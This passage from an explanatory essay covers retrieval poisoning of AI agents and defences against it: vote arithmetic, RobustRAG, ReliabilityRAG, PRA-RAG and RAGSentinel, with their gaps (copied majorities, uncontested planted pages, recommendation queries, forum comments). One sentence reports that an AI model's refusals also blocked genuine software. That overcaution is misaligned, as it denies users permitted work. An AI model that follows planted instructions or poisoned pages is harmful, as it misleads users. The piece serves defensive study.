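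Suppose five sources answer the same question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Suppose also that all the wrong ones give the same wrong answer. A majority is then wrong when three, four or five of the sources are wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

If five sources each err independently 10% of the time, the majority errs 0.86% of the time, about a twelfth as often as a single source. This figure covers the ten ways exactly three sources can be wrong, the five ways four can be, and the one way all five can be. A real majority might do better because honest mistakes tend to differ from one another, but a poisoner's false sources would agree.

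Now add a 5% chance of a common cause that makes all five wrong together. In the remaining 95% of cases, the sources behave as before:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 = 0.058

The majority now errs 5.8% of the time, almost seven times as often. The same calculation for other numbers of sources gives:

| Sources | No common cause | 1% chance of a common cause | 5% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
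| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Adding sources can't reduce the chance of error below the chance that a common cause makes them all fail. Three sources with a 1% chance of failing together do better than nine with a 5% chance. A ship's officer therefore gains more from one bearing on a lighthouse than from another screen fed by the same receiver.

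### Ten pages, one post

Ten web pages that repeat one Reddit post give an AI agent no more evidence than the post itself. Extra searches may not help much, because different queries often return the same popular pages.

An agent would do better to count a claim's separate origins than the pages that repeat it. It could check whether pages link to the same post, share unusual wording or repeat the same odd detail, and count those that do as one source. This would catch copying, but it would miss differently written pages by the same person. In tests by Chen and colleagues, such pages misled Gemini 3 Flash far more often than copies did.

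An airline's own website is a better check on its phone number than more forum posts, because a scammer can post a false number on a hundred forums without changing the website.

### Answering from each page separately

A language model normally reads all the retrieved pages together, so one malicious page can affect how the model treats the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each page, or small group of pages, separately and the system then combines the answers. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of retrieved documents.)

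The simplest way to combine answers is a vote. Suppose a system retrieves ten pages about the highest mountain, one of which may be malicious. Of the nine honest pages, six produce the answer Everest, two produce K2, and one has nothing relevant. Everest leads by four votes, and the malicious page can add only one vote to a rival, so Everest wins whatever that page contains. This holds whenever the winner's lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of malicious pages.

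Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Mount Everest" and "the highest mountain is named Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without the pages.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers proved that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote, within a fixed limit on malicious pages (one in ten in their main tests). In simulated attacks, the attacker's success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%. The 38% figure is much lower than 71% because it covers the worst possible attack, and because the researchers counted a question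 as unprotected if it had too many possible outcomes to check.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the keyword count with a search for contradictions. The model again answers from each page separately, and a smaller program checks every pair of answers for a conflict. The system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked search results. The model then reads the chosen pages together and writes the final answer.

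They tested this with ten pages per question and planted instructions in one of them. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Task and system | No attack | Top-ranked page attacked | Lowest-ranked page attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions, ordinary system | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| News questions, RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| News questions, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Biographies, ordinary system | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
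| Biographies, RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies, ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

Another language model scored the biographies from 0 to 100. RobustRAG resisted the attacks but wrote poorer biographies even without an attack, because a list of keywords loses much of what a longer text needs. ReliabilityRAG avoided most of that loss. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false facts.

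Their mathematical guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are malicious and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. Under those conditions, the chance of a malicious page getting through approaches zero as the number of pages grows, so the guarantee provides little assurance for a system that reads only ten.

Both methods cost more than an ordinary answer. With ten pages, ReliabilityRAG makes eleven calls to the model instead of one: ten for the separate answers and one for the final answer. It also makes up to 45 comparisons with the smaller program. An agent can generate the separate answers in parallel, which saves time but not money.

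### Cheaper ways to find the majority

Two methods from 2026 compare the pages before the main model reads them. One of them, *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It takes small groups of pages, finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups, and combines the pages in the group at the centre of that cluster.

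The guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of poisoned pages, which is stricter than requiring more than half of the pages to be clean. For example, ten pages form 45 pairs. If two pages are poisoned, 28 of the pairs are clean, which is a majority. If three are poisoned, 21 pairs are clean and the guarantee fails, even though seven of the ten pages are clean.

With a fifth of the retrieved texts poisoned, the method answered 71% of questions correctly on MS MARCO, a standard set of search questions, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. The guarantee limits how far poisoned pages can shift the combined representation, which does not ensure that the final answer is right. Tan and colleagues also describe their assumptions inconsistently. In one place they assume only that most groups are clean, and in another they also assume that clean and poisoned pages are separable.

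*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each page changes the internal state of a separate language model and removes the pages that push it in an unusual direction. The main model then needs only one call. Quan, Gao and colleagues prove that this removes all the poisoned pages if they make up less than half of the total and their effects on the internal state differ enough from those of the honest pages. They report consistently low attack success on three sets of questions with three families of models.

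Quan and colleagues criticise earlier agreement checks because an attacker can write several false documents that support one another. But their own proof covers such documents only when they are a minority.

### What the guarantees leave out

All these guarantees hold only if the number of malicious pages stays under a limit, but on the open web nobody knows that number. If six of ten retrieved pages copied one false post, the false claim has a majority. The search engine may have created that majority by returning the copies, without any further work by the attacker.

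Checking sources against each other is harder when few pages cover a topic. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG ignore pages that can't answer the question, which is sensible when the others can. But if a planted page is the only one with an answer, no other page contradicts it. Xiang and colleagues argue that a reliable answer is possible only when useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones, since otherwise even a person relying on those pages would fail. The false write-ups about new security flaws, described earlier, also had no competing accounts.

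The contradiction check may miss poisoned pages when a user asks for recommendations. An invented restaurant doesn't contradict a real one, so the system could keep both pages. Shen and colleagues expect an attacker's product to conflict with the honest answers, as it would for a question such as which car sells best.

The preference for high-ranked pages also helps less on sites that the public can edit. Pushing a new website to the top of the results is hard, as Shen and colleagues argue, but an attacker may not need to, because a comment on a popular Reddit thread appears under the thread's existing rank.

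Answering from each document separately also fails when the evidence is spread across several, as in the *DRNoise* tests. A model that sees one business record at a time may answer "I don't know" for each, while the false summary gives a complete answer. RobustRAG can group pages to reduce this problem, but ten pages in groups of two provide only five votes, so one malicious page spoils a fifth of them.

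### What to do when sources disagree

When two sources disagree, something may be wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which source to believe. If a tie-breaker that shares nothing with either source is available, the system should use it first. Otherwise the system has to act without knowing which source is right, and every way of doing so has drawbacks.

An autonomous system can keep using the last good value, but that value goes out of date. Some air traffic control systems do this when they lose radar data, by projecting an aircraft's track forward from its last known position. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles a minute, so if it turns just after the data stop, the projected position may be more than ten miles off within two minutes. The system also has to know when its data were last good. If false data were introduced gradually, the stored value may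 already be wrong. An agent that falls back on an old copy of a web page risks repeating an error that the site has since corrected.

Slowing down gives time to check. Controllers can put more space between aircraft or limit the number entering a sector, and a ship can reduce speed before it reaches a shoal. These measures reduce capacity and cause delays. RTÉ notes that airlines burn more fuel when they route flights around an affected area. An agent slows down by running more searches, which cost money and help only if they reach an independent source.

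Asking a person works best when that person has information the machine lacks. A controller with working radar can give a lost crew a heading, but an officer checking another screen fed by the same receiver will see the same error. People also have limited attention. CANSO lists fatigue, rusty skills in older navigation methods and loss of trust in equipment among the effects on controllers, and advises extra staff for affected sectors. An agent that asks its user about every small conflict may train the user to approve everything.

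The system can also decline to act. In the control region that CANSO describes, interference in 2024 led to six diversions, four abandoned landings and three abandoned take-offs. Each used extra time and fuel but avoided a manoeuvre with doubtful data. An aircraft in the air can decline a particular landing, but it has to land somewhere. An agent can usually stop more freely, though a refusal leaves the user without help, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals also covered genuine software.

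The choice depends on the stakes. If p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and D the cost of declining, declining is better when:

p × L > D

In the example of five sources with a common cause, the chance of error was 5.8%. If calling a false airline number would cost the user £400, the expected loss is about £23. Looking up the number on the airline's website takes a minute, so the agent should send the user there. If a wrong restaurant costs the user a £10 bus trip, the expected loss is 58p, and most people would prefer a suggestion with a warning that only one page mentions the place.
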